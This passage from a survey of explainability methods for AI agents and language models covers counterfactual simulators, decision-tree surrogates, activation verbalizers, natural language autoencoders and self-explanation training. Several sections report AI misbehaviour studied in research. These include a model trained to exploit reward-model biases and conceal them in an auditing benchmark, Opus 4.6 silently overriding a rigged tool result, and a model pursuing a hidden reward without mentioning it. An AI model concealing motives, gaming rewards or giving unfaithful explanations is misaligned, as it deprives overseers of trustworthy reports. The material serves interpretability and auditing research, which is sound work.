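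Suppose a user asks why vehicle 0 moved into the left lane. AXIS first converts what the car observed into text, with sequences of steering and acceleration summarized as named manoeuvres such as changing lanes. The language model can then send the simulator four kinds of query:

- `add` puts in another vehicle with a given starting point and destination.
- `remove` takes a vehicle out.
- `whatif` makes a vehicle perform a different manoeuvre at a given time.
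- `what` looks up what a vehicle was doing at a given time.

After a change, the simulator runs the scene again and the other vehicles react according to their policies. The language model receives the result, including how well the car did on measures such as travel time, and drafts an explanation. It then either sends another query or stops, with a limit of ten rounds. When it stops, it writes a final explanation from all the results. In the lane-change example, one model's queries showed that vehicle 0 had to slow down a lot if it stayed in its lane, because vehicle 1 was merging into that lane. When vehicle 1 did not merge, vehicle 0 stayed in its lane. These results are much stronger evidence that the merging car caused the lane change than a comment that only mentions a nearby car.

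Gyevnár and colleagues evaluated AXIS with five language models on ten scenarios, with up to three questions about each. In two scenarios another driver behaved irrationally, and in three some vehicles were hidden from view. The baseline was the same language model with a description of the scene but no simulator. The only judge was a separate language model, Claude 3.5. It rated how well each explanation matched an expert's, from 1 to 5, and used the explanation to pick the car's goal and next action from four options. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the baseline and the second is AXIS.

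| Model | Correctness (1–5) | Goal accuracy | Next-action accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 0.50 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.45 |
| Llama 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 0.45 → 0.64 | 0.27 → 0.64 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 0.55 → 0.68 | 0.59 → 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.59 → 0.50 |

Correctness rose for all five models, and goal accuracy rose for four. Next-action accuracy fell for three, and for two of these it was lower than the 0.53 that Claude 3.5 achieved with no explanation. The samples are small, with at most 30 questions per model, so a change of 0.14 represents about four answers.

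The evaluation design also favours AXIS on correctness. For each question, Gyevnár and colleagues reported the AXIS explanation from the round with the best combined score for correctness and preference, while the baseline had only one attempt. Picking the best of several attempts would raise the average even if the simulator contributed nothing, and a real user would not have a judge to pick the best round. Gyevnár and colleagues did not use the goal scores to select rounds, so those scores are somewhat better evidence that the experiments help.

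Preference ratings fell for three of the five models. Claude 3.5 often marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, details that Gyevnár and colleagues think people might find unnecessary. They plan to repeat the evaluation with human judges.

AXIS avoids the errors of a surrogate because its evidence comes from the policy itself, but it needs a simulator in which the builder can override what each agent does. It is also slower, because the models used about five rounds on average and each round takes a simulation and two calls to the language model. AXIS therefore suits answering questions after a drive better than giving live commentary. *TalkToAgent* (2025) takes a related approach to industrial control. Its language models match an operator's question to a suitable explanation tool and generate counterfactuals for an agent that controls a system of four water tanks.

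### When the copy differs from the agent

The explanations from Zhang and colleagues' method describe the tree, so they can be true of the agent only as far as the tree matches it. The usual measure of the match, *fidelity*, is the share of states in which the two choose the same action:

F = (1/|S|) Σₛ 1{π̂(s) = π(s)},

where the term in the sum is 1 if the tree and the agent agree in state s and 0 if they do not. In the search-and-rescue task, the trees matched the agents on 83 to 96 percent of moves under Search and Rescue, and on all moves under Fixed. The match was 78 percent in a version of *Pac-Man* and 75 percent in BabyAI, a simple navigation task.

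When the tree and the agent disagree, Zhang and colleagues withhold the explanation. This is a sensible precaution, but it leaves a quarter of the moves in BabyAI unexplained. These probably include many of the unusual moves, which an operator would most want to understand. The accuracy figures presumably cover only moves where the two agreed, so they overstate how often a user would receive a correct explanation.

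A tree can choose the same actions as the agent for different reasons. Suppose that in every recorded game the rubble happened to be in the northern rooms. The tree could test whether a room is in the north while the agent looked for rubble. Fidelity would be 100 percent because the two would agree on every move, but the explanation would be wrong. The difference would appear only in a building with rubble in the south.

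A surrogate still distinguishes agents that the *Frogger* commentator would treat alike. A tree trained on the faulty frog that always goes right would contain only the instruction to go right, with no tests, making the fault obvious. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) describes a real case in which an agent for the arcade game *Ms. Pac-Man* took the same action throughout the recorded games, so its tree consisted of that one action. But a tree trained only on chosen actions can't distinguish a frog that strongly prefers going right from one that barely prefers it.

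An average over all states can also hide errors at important moments. Qian and colleagues had their surrogates play *LunarLander*, a game about landing a spacecraft, in place of the original agents. One tree agreed with its agent in 78 percent of states but reached only 45.6 percent of the agent's score, presumably because some of its mistakes came at critical points in the descent. A surrogate based on logistic regression agreed in only 73 percent of states but reached 198.4 percent of the agent's score. Qian and colleagues treat the score as their main measure and fidelity as secondary. Fidelity seems more important for explanation, because a surrogate that plays twice as well as the agent is doing something different, so its reasons are not the agent's.

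A builder can raise fidelity by allowing a larger tree, but larger trees are harder to read. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) reports trees with about 1,800 tests when a path could contain at most 15, and about 4,200 when the limit was 20. Nobody could take in a whole tree of that size. Using only the path for the current state solves this problem, since 20 tests fit easily in a prompt, but the user then sees individual decisions rather than the overall policy.

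Zhang and colleagues accept that their explanations may not represent the agent's actual decision process. They argue that an explanation only needs to be faithful enough to be useful, just as people get by with rough ideas of what other people and pets are thinking. Like the *Frogger* rationales, such explanations may be enough for a teammate but not for an investigator, who needs to know whether the agent was responding to the rubble or to something that usually appears with it.

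### Agents that work from images

Each input to a decision tree must be meaningful on its own, such as whether a room contains rubble. The *Pac-Man* agent in Zhang and colleagues' tests had a list of facts about nearby walls, food and ghosts. The method does not work directly on images because a reader cannot interpret a single pixel on its own.

Qian and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using a neural network to compress each game screen into 16 numbers, which the tree then tests. Given the tree's path for one *Ms. Pac-Man* move, the language model explained that the agent chose action 7 because feature F13 was above its threshold while F7 and F11 were below theirs. This describes the tree accurately, but nobody knows what F13 represents. *LunarLander* provides named quantities, so a path can show that the main engine fired because the craft was falling quickly. Qian and colleagues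 hope to use models that handle both images and language to give the features meaningful names. Those names would need checking, because a wrong name would make every explanation that used it wrong.

### Testing the draft on the agent itself

When a surrogate may not match the agent, one remedy is to treat its explanation as a draft and test it on the real agent. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) do this in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* with explanations that a language model drafts from several analysis tools. Their method, FAX, splits the draft into claims. For each doubtful claim, it edits the state in a way that should change the agent's action if the claim is true, then runs the agent. For example, to test the claim that an agent made a stone pickaxe to get iron, FAX can remove the iron from the state. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, FAX drops or rewrites the claim.

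Kim, Mun and colleagues tested FAX on three agents with different priorities in Crafter, a survival game. A language model used each explanation to make five predictions about what the agent would do in edited states, and the researchers ran the agent to check them. With FAX, 46 percent of the predictions were right, compared with 17 percent when FAX's tests were removed and 18 percent when they were replaced with a request that the language model reconsider its draft. Nearly all the text written by language models scored between 0.95 and 0.99 out of 1 for fluency, so readers could not use fluency to judge which explanations to believe.

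More than half of the predictions still failed with FAX. The scoring may also favour FAX over systems that work differently, because both FAX and the scoring edit states and run the agent. Even so, the gain came from running the agent, not from asking the language model to think again. One could check the engineer's path the same way, by removing the rubble from room (2, 2), running the engineer again and seeing whether it still goes east.

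## Translating a model's activations into text

FAX tests an explanation by rerunning the agent. When the agent is a language model, a builder can also examine its activations, the numbers its layers produce as it processes text. One layer of a fairly small model produces several thousand of these numbers for each word, and they mean nothing to a human reader. A *verbalizer* is a second language model that takes activations as input and writes text about them.

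### Asking questions about a vector

A language model converts each *token*, a word or part of a word, into a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers that revise them. An activation from one of the layers is also a vector, so software can insert it into a prompt where a token's vector would normally go. *Activation Oracles: simply explained* gives an example of such a prompt:

`Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this positive sentiment?`

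The first three question marks are placeholders, and each receives an activation from layer 18 of the model under study. LatentQA, an early method of this kind, replaced the placeholder's vector with the activation. Activation Oracles, which build on LatentQA, add the activation to the vector that is already there:

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + (‖hᵢ‖ / ‖vᵢ‖) vᵢ,

where hᵢ is the placeholder's vector after the second layer, vᵢ is the activation, and the double bars stand for a vector's length. The fraction rescales the activation to the length of hᵢ, so that activations from different layers or models have a comparable effect.

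Language models can describe inserted vectors a little without training, but training helps a great deal. Correct answers to train on are hard to find because nobody knows what an activation means. LatentQA takes activations from conversations in which an instruction determines the answer. In an example that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reproduce, a user asks an assistant for a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The verbalizer receives an activation from that conversation and a question about how the assistant engages the user, and it learns to answer that the assistant presents paradoxes.

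Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers on a wider mix of tasks and tested them on models unlike any in the training data. The verbalizers recovered information that a model had learned in fine-tuning and that appeared nowhere in the input text. In an example from Anthropic's summary of the paper, a model was trained to play Taboo by giving hints about a secret word without ever stating it, and the verbalizer could name the word.

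The answers are less dependable when the person asking does not already know what to expect. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that publicly released oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and gave confident but fabricated details when pressed for specifics. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own question-answering verbalizers and found that rewording a question could shift scores by 10 percent in either direction. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that better training data modestly reduced both vagueness and confabulation.

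### Natural language autoencoders

Somebody also has to suspect the answer before they can ask the right question. An early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt entirely in English. Few people would have thought to ask whether the model represented the user as a Russian speaker, but open-ended descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian long before the reply began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then looked for and found faulty training data in which prompts had been translated into English but their responses had been left in the original language.

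These descriptions came from a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA). An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds the input from the compressed version. In an NLA, the input is an activation and the compressed version is a passage of English. The verbalizer writes the passage, and a second model, the *reconstructor*, turns it back into a vector. Both start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation.

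A copy of the model with no extra training writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and summarizes what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.

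After that, the summaries drop out and the two models train on reconstruction alone. They minimize

L = E[‖h − R(z)‖²],

where h is an activation, z is the verbalizer's description of it, R(z) is the vector that the reconstructor builds from the description, and E is the average over activations and descriptions. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to produce those with the smallest error. A penalty keeps its writing close to the style of the warm start, because the objective does not require readable text. In early runs without the warm start, some descriptions turned into garble while reconstruction went on improving.

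The usual score is the *fraction of variance explained*,

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²],

where h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the system does no better than guessing the average every time.

A made-up example with two numbers per activation shows the arithmetic. Suppose the activation from a poem about a rabbit is (1, 0) and the activation from a tax form is (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5), and each activation lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from it. For the poem, the verbalizer tries two descriptions:

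- "A poem about an animal" leads the reconstructor to (0.8, 0.6), an error of 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40.
- "The next line will end in 'rabbit'" leads to (0.96, 0.28), an error of about 0.08.

Training favours the second description. If the error for the tax form is 0.22, the average error is 0.15 and the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.70. A third description, which falsely identifies the text as a recipe for rabbit stew, would receive the same reward as the true one if the reconstructor also turned it into (0.96, 0.28).

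### Results on three Claude models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, using a layer about two-thirds of the way through each model. The NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. To check whether the descriptions also became more informative, the researchers used five tests in which they could predict what an activation would contain, such as a user's occupation when the user had hinted at it. Scores improved during training for all three models, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the Opus 4.6 NLA rose from 83 to 86 percent on a classification test.

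The Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest FVE of the three but did best on four of the five tests, so a builder can't use FVE to judge which of two models has the more informative descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model reading the original text would probably do well on all five tests, which means the tests can't show that an NLA reveals anything the text does not.

A case from the safety audit of Opus 4.6 comes closer to explaining a decision. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that answer. The descriptions mentioned deception only when the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente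 and colleagues concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

They then checked the account with an attribution graph, a separate technique that estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the problem, and it contributed more to the output than a feature for numbers ending in 92 that came from the tool's result. The descriptions suggested that the earlier answer produced the output, but the evidence for this came from the graph.

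### The auditing benchmark

A larger experiment tested whether NLAs help an investigator who does not know what is wrong with a model. The target was a version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training material included invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models (the programs that score a model's answers during training), such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The investigator was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it succeeded if its report identified the motive behind the odd behaviour.

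According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with no access to the target's training data won 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. One of those tools was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into learned features that somebody then has to label. NLAs also helped agents that could search all the training data. They didn't help agents that could search only the early training data, because a plain search almost immediately found the invented documents it contained.

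The improvement is large in relative terms, but the agents still failed at least 85 percent of the time. Two design choices may also have favoured the NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained it at a layer near the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a relevant feature. NLAs trained at a later layer did not mention reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to use. The researchers also extended an existing grading rule to credit evidence from a model's internals, which they thought the old rule undervalued. The new rule applied to every agent, but it matters most for tools that put such evidence into words.

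### False details

As in the rabbit stew example, the NLA often makes claims that the input text doesn't support. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) cite figures for Opus 4.6 showing that the text supported 64 percent of the NLA's claims about themes, 28 percent of those about named people or things, and 24 percent of those about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

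Zhang and Turner tested how much the objective depends on truth. They trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They gave the first the usual warm start and warm-started the second on statements that Claude was asked to make related to the text but false. After the warm start, the second NLA had an FVE of 0.33, against 0.61 for the first. By the end of reinforcement learning it had almost caught up, at 0.68 against 0.70, but only 0.7 percent of its claims were plausible given the text. For the first NLA, that share fell from 21 percent before reinforcement learning to 7.6 percent after.

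A reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a description that is almost entirely false. One possible reason, which Zhang and Turner point out, is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. When they trained an NLA only on the part of each summary about the last word, it reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also vary with the text in a way that the reconstructor learns to decode. Training did remove useless content. When Claude ended every summary with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, that sentence disappeared from the NLA's output within 100 training steps.

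These NLAs were small and had little training data, and their claims were much less accurate than the Opus 4.6 NLA's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not dispute that individual claims are unreliable, and they advise reading descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, and confirming important findings with another method.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried to fix the problem in training by having Claude reward true claims and penalize false ones. Mossing also worked on the original NLAs. Using this reward throughout training reduced false claims, but largely by making the text vague. For a notice about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, an ordinary NLA wrongly named two other universities, while the NLA trained with the extra reward mentioned only a "likely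 university setting". Limiting the reward to 50 steps at the end of training improved accuracy with little of this vagueness. But the reward covers only claims that Claude can check against the text and its likely continuations. Claims about the model's inner state are neither rewarded nor penalized, so the method gives no direct reason to trust them more.

### Descriptions that summarize the input

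The warm start teaches a verbalizer to summarize text, and it may learn little else afterward. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes an experiment by Audrey Anurin in which one model's reconstructor could still use descriptions from another model's verbalizer. The mismatch removed roughly 20 to 60 percent of the gains from reinforcement learning. Anurin concluded that much of the reconstruction quality came from common-sense summaries of the prompt.

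Activation Oracles face a similar objection, known as *text inversion*. Much of their training consists of predicting the words near an activation, so they can answer a question by recovering those words and reasoning from them. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) showed that a system given only the input text could solve existing verbalizer benchmarks. They also found that verbalizers often reported facts learned in their own training, whether or not the model under study had learned them.

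The best evidence against the strongest version of this objection comes from models trained to hide a secret word. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers to twelve models fine-tuned to hint at a word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. The descriptions stated the secret word at 14 to 27 percent of positions. A verbalizer could have guessed some of these from the hints, but Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions mentioned the word most often at the token that opens the model's turn, before the model has given any hint in that turn.

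Bazzani and Mossing also asked Qwen3-8B, another small open model, to guess facts such as the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen usually did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the essay, so the descriptions contained information that the model had but could not readily report. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen did with either, using only the essay. A user with access to a stronger model may therefore learn more by giving it the text.

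Another of Bazzani and Mossing's tests is more relevant to explaining decisions. Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option 30 times in a row and then marked a wrong one. They reran the last question without the square to find out whether the square had caused the model's mistake, and had Claude try to infer this from a description of the activation at the square. Scores rose early in training and then levelled off, and none of the improvements to the NLA helped. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and others in which several activation-based methods, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. If so, a better verbalizer can't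 supply that information, and the builder has to run the model again to get it.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Reconstruction rewards a description for picking out one activation among many. Chalnev, who independently invented a similar method, found in *Cycle-consistent activation oracles* (2026) that descriptions led back to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. Chalnev said this mostly confirmed that the cycle was working, "not that the descriptions are good".

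Denamganaï tested a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on 40 conversations. For each conversation, the reconstructor turned the original description and several alternatives into vectors, and Denamganaï compared how close each vector was to the real activation. The original was closer than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternatives were copies of the original with one claim made false, the original was closer in only 60.2 percent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50 percent. This second result comes from 35 conversations, and its 95 percent confidence interval, from 47.1 to 72.8 percent, includes chance.

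In one pair, the only difference was that "trademark" had become "copyright". On average, a single false claim increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation by 0.06 degrees. Light rewording that kept every claim intact increased it by 1.78 degrees, so the reconstructor was more sensitive to rewording than to a false claim. Substituting the description of another conversation increased the angle by 23.86 degrees.

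Denamganaï assumes that the original descriptions are true, but they may not be, which could account for part of the result. Zhang and Turner found that most claims were false in descriptions from the NLAs they trained on the same family of model. If the conversation was never about trademarks, there is no reason to expect "trademark" to produce a better reconstruction than "copyright". The altered claims were also all about the conversation, which a person could read, so the experiment does not test claims about the model's plans. It does give builders good reason not to use the reconstruction score to check individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached a milder version of the same conclusion. They found that deleting true claims from a description hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was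 true.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a sentence can contain enough information to rebuild an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. The best reply comes from experiments in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description and changed the model's activation to match. In one experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but Opus 4.6 had read in its system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference between them to the model's activation. This increased the share of odd answers more than adding a random vector did.

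Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief that influenced the choice. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the added vector works like a new instruction that even numbers incur a penalty. On that reading, the experiment shows that the state at that point affects the answer, but not that it is a belief. The weaker reading seems safer. A random vector is also a less demanding control than the scrambled labels Eftekharizadeh used. And the behaviour was fragile, since the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

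### The cost per token

An NLA for a Claude model writes about 500 tokens to describe one activation, and the model under study produces a new activation at every token. Describing every token of a 300-token message would therefore take about 150,000 tokens. If the verbalizer is as large and as fast as the model under study, it takes about as long to write one description as that model takes to write 500 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Training also takes a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

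An NLA therefore can't keep up with a running agent token by token. It could instead describe selected tokens, such as the last one before each tool call, and extra copies of the NLA could describe several at once. The delay would still limit which decisions a person could stop in time. The choice of token also matters, because the relevant information may appear at only a few. In a test where Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected it was being evaluated, descriptions of tokens right next to that remark did not mention the suspicion.

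Bazzani and Mossing reduced the computation by describing the average activation of up to 256 consecutive tokens and limiting each description to 150 tokens. With a 64-token average, this limit allows about 2.3 tokens of description per token of the agent's text. Averaging suits information that persists over a passage. When Qwen3-8B invented a result because a tool had failed, wider averages made the descriptions more likely to indicate the invention, until the averaging window became longer than the invented passage. Secret words, which appeared mainly at one token, became harder to detect as the window grew.

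### One verbalizer for several models

An NLA starts from copies of one particular model, so a new model would seem to need a new NLA unless it is closely related to the original. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs work on lightly fine-tuned versions of their original model with little loss of explained variance. A builder who updates an agent in small steps may therefore be able to keep the same verbalizer for a while.

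For unrelated models, *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses one shared verbalizer and trains a small adapter for each new model. The adapter converts the new model's activations into vectors that the verbalizer can process like words. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, a verbalizer built on the smaller Qwen3-4B scored 0.274 for overlap with reference answers, and one built on Llama itself scored 0.286. Using a 4-billion-parameter verbalizer for a 12-billion-parameter model reduced the main training stage from 26.5 to 11.6 processor-hours per pass through the data.

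In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) use an even simpler adapter, which multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant. The adapter learns from ordinary text that both models process, so it requires no new explanations. Their verbalizer describes sparse autoencoder features instead of whole activations. The largest version's explanations agreed with existing ones for about half of a general sample of features.

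The cross-model scores are stronger evidence of access to the input than of access to the model's reasoning. In its main comparison, *Universal Activation Verbalizer* takes activations from the very start of the network, where the model has done little more than read the text, and asks about facts and topics in that text. The paper describes the output as a readout of a representation, not a causal explanation. It also reads only language models, whereas a neural network that plays *Frogger* produces no text from which an adapter could learn.

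## Asking or training a model to explain itself

Most people who want to know why a language model gave an answer ask it. The model then writes new text, one token at a time, just as it wrote the answer.

Ordinary training does little to make a model's explanation match the computation behind its decision. A model first learns to predict text that people wrote, including their explanations of their own choices. Later training rewards the replies that human raters or a scoring program prefer. Neither stage checks an explanation against what the network computed, and the people who write the examples and rate the replies don't know what that was. The model learns what explanations usually sound like, so its explanation will be right when the usual one happens to match the computation.

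While a transformer writes its explanation, it still has access to some information about the earlier computation, because it can attend to the activations it produced when it read the question and wrote the answer. Only experiments can show whether it uses them in the explanation.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude Haiku 3.5 does simple addition. For 36 + 59, one group of features estimated the sum at about 92. Another group used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they produced 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, which is the method schools teach.

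Carrying is a valid way to add 36 and 59, so a user who checked this explanation step by step would find no mistake, even though the network used a different method. The network presumably learned to describe addition from people's written explanations, and learned to add by getting better at predicting the digits of the answer. Nothing in training required its description to match its method. Someone who had never examined the network would have given the same explanation, much as the outsiders in Nisbett and Wilson's studies gave the same reasons as the participants.

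### Training on measured answers

If the training data contains no true explanations of the model, a builder can produce some. Li and colleagues measure facts about a target model M with outside procedures, then train an explainer model to state those facts. For a question q, the procedure T supplies the correct explanation T(M, q), and training minimizes

L = −E[log p(T(M, q) | q)],

where p is the probability that the explainer gives to the correct explanation and E is the average over questions. This is the usual way to train a language model to reproduce a text. The difference is that the text reports a measurement of the model. The questions are of three types:

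- *Feature descriptions:* What kind of input activates a particular direction in the network? Automated tools write the training answers, such as "city names", from the text on which that direction is most active.
- *Activation patching:* What happens to the output if an activation changes? The researchers run the model on "Paris is the capital of", swap in an activation from "Rome is the capital of", and record whether the answer changes to Italy.
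- *Input ablation:* Would the answer change without part of the input? The researchers add a hint such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question and run the model with and without it.

For the first two types, the explainer receives an activation as part of its input, as a verbalizer does. The third type uses only words and most resembles a user asking why the model chose an answer. Li and colleagues made the hint change the answer in about half of the cases, but before training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change in only 8.6 percent. The table shows how often three explainers correctly predicted both whether Qwen3-8B's output would change and what the output would be.

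| Explainer | Activation patching | Input ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B learned to describe its own features from only tens of thousands of examples. With 1,024 examples per layer, or 0.8 percent of the full set, it reached 71 to 89 percent of its final scores, depending on the measure. Qwen3-8B, trained on the same examples to describe Llama's features, reached 24 to 66 percent of its own final scores, which were lower than Llama's.

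### Why a model may explain itself better

Qwen3-8B explained its own computations better than Llama explained them on both tasks in the table. Li and colleagues call this advantage *privileged access*, meaning that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them.

The results for feature descriptions suggest that an explainer does well when its activations resemble the target's. A model's activations resemble its own more than any other model's, which could produce a model's advantage in explaining itself without any self-monitoring. A language model judged how closely each description of Llama-3.1-8B's features matched the existing label. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100, but two close relatives, Llama-3-8B and a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions, scored 77.0 and 77.1. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The much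 larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9 when the adapter that converted the activations started from random values, and 74.1 when the adapter had first learned to match the two models' activations.

The advantage on hints may have another source. A model could judge whether its answer would change without the hint by working out what it would answer in that case. Qwen is well placed to do this for Qwen because it tends to give the same answers. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) makes a similar point about an experiment by Binder and others, in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than an equally informed outside model did. The first model may have simulated itself. Such a simulation can still help a user who wants to know what the agent would do in a slightly different situation. But it yields a prediction about another run, which can be correct even if the model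 retains nothing about how it made the original decision.

### Keeping the report tied to the model

Training a model to explain itself also changes the model. Li and colleagues measured the original and trained a copy, so the copy learned to describe its former self. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, examined what happens when the copy starts to behave differently. They added a penalty to the training objective:

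L = −E[log p(e | q)] + λ E[KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))],

where e is the measured explanation, p₀ and p are the probabilities that the original and the trained model give to each answer y to an input x, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues used the same measure to keep their driving commentator's attention close to the controller's.

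Qwen3-8B's behaviour still drifted a little during training. Where the drift changed the correct explanation, the model's explanations matched its new behaviour 79 percent of the time for hints, 82 percent for moral judgements of people's stories and 63 percent for refusals, even though every training example described the old behaviour. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the original model better. Guo and colleagues also swapped activations between runs on the hint questions. Swaps that shifted the answer tended to shift the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the answer and the explanation came to depend on the same activations. If the result holds for larger models, a builder who updates an agent in small steps may not need to repeat every measurement after each update.

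High accuracy alone does not show that a model's report depends on its internal state. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report how active one of their neurons was. Suppose the neuron responds to city names (an invented example). The model could report a high value because the text contains "Paris", without using the neuron's value. They call this *causal bypass*, and tested for it by overwriting the neuron's value and checking whether the report changed to match.

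After ordinary training, the reports closely tracked the neurons' natural values. But when those values were overwritten, reports on neurons in late layers matched the new values no better than chance, except at the final token. Adding overwritten values to the training data fixed most of this problem and made reports more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. The models still could not report on neurons or layers missing from the training data. Tang and colleagues accept a report as faithful only if it is accurate about natural states and changes when someone alters the state.

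A model may also be able to identify an influence on its decision and still leave it out of its explanation. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report. If adding the word "secretly" changes the model's view of Jordan's motive from being helpful to taking credit, a faithful explanation should mention that word. Cheah and colleagues first trained two 8-billion-parameter models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted phrase had changed their decision. The correlation between these answers and the truth rose from near zero to over 0.66, but the models still struggled to mention the phrase in their explanations.

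Cheah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on the explanations. They rewarded the model for mentioning an inserted phrase that had changed its decision, or for leaving out one that had not. The correlation between a phrase's influence and whether the model mentioned it reached 0.66 on the kinds of questions used in training and 0.69 on a new set. But training on random phrases carried over only weakly to statements of the user's opinion, and only in one of the two models. Builders should therefore train and test the explanations that users will read, with the kinds of influence that matter in use.

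### Injected concepts

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can report on their internal states without special training for it. Nobody knows in advance what a correct report would be, so Lindsey planted a known concept for the model to report. Lindsey first recorded the model's activations for a prompt about a word such as "bread" and subtracted the average for other words, which gave a vector representing the concept. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts", asked whether it detected one and what it was about, and added the vector to the model's activations while it processed this prompt.

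Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, detected and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before naming the concept. In 100 trials without an injection, the public versions of Claude gave no false alarms. Injections also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

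Most trials failed. In one, a model injected with "ocean" denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm. Successful reports often included details that Lindsey could not verify, such as the thought feeling out of place.

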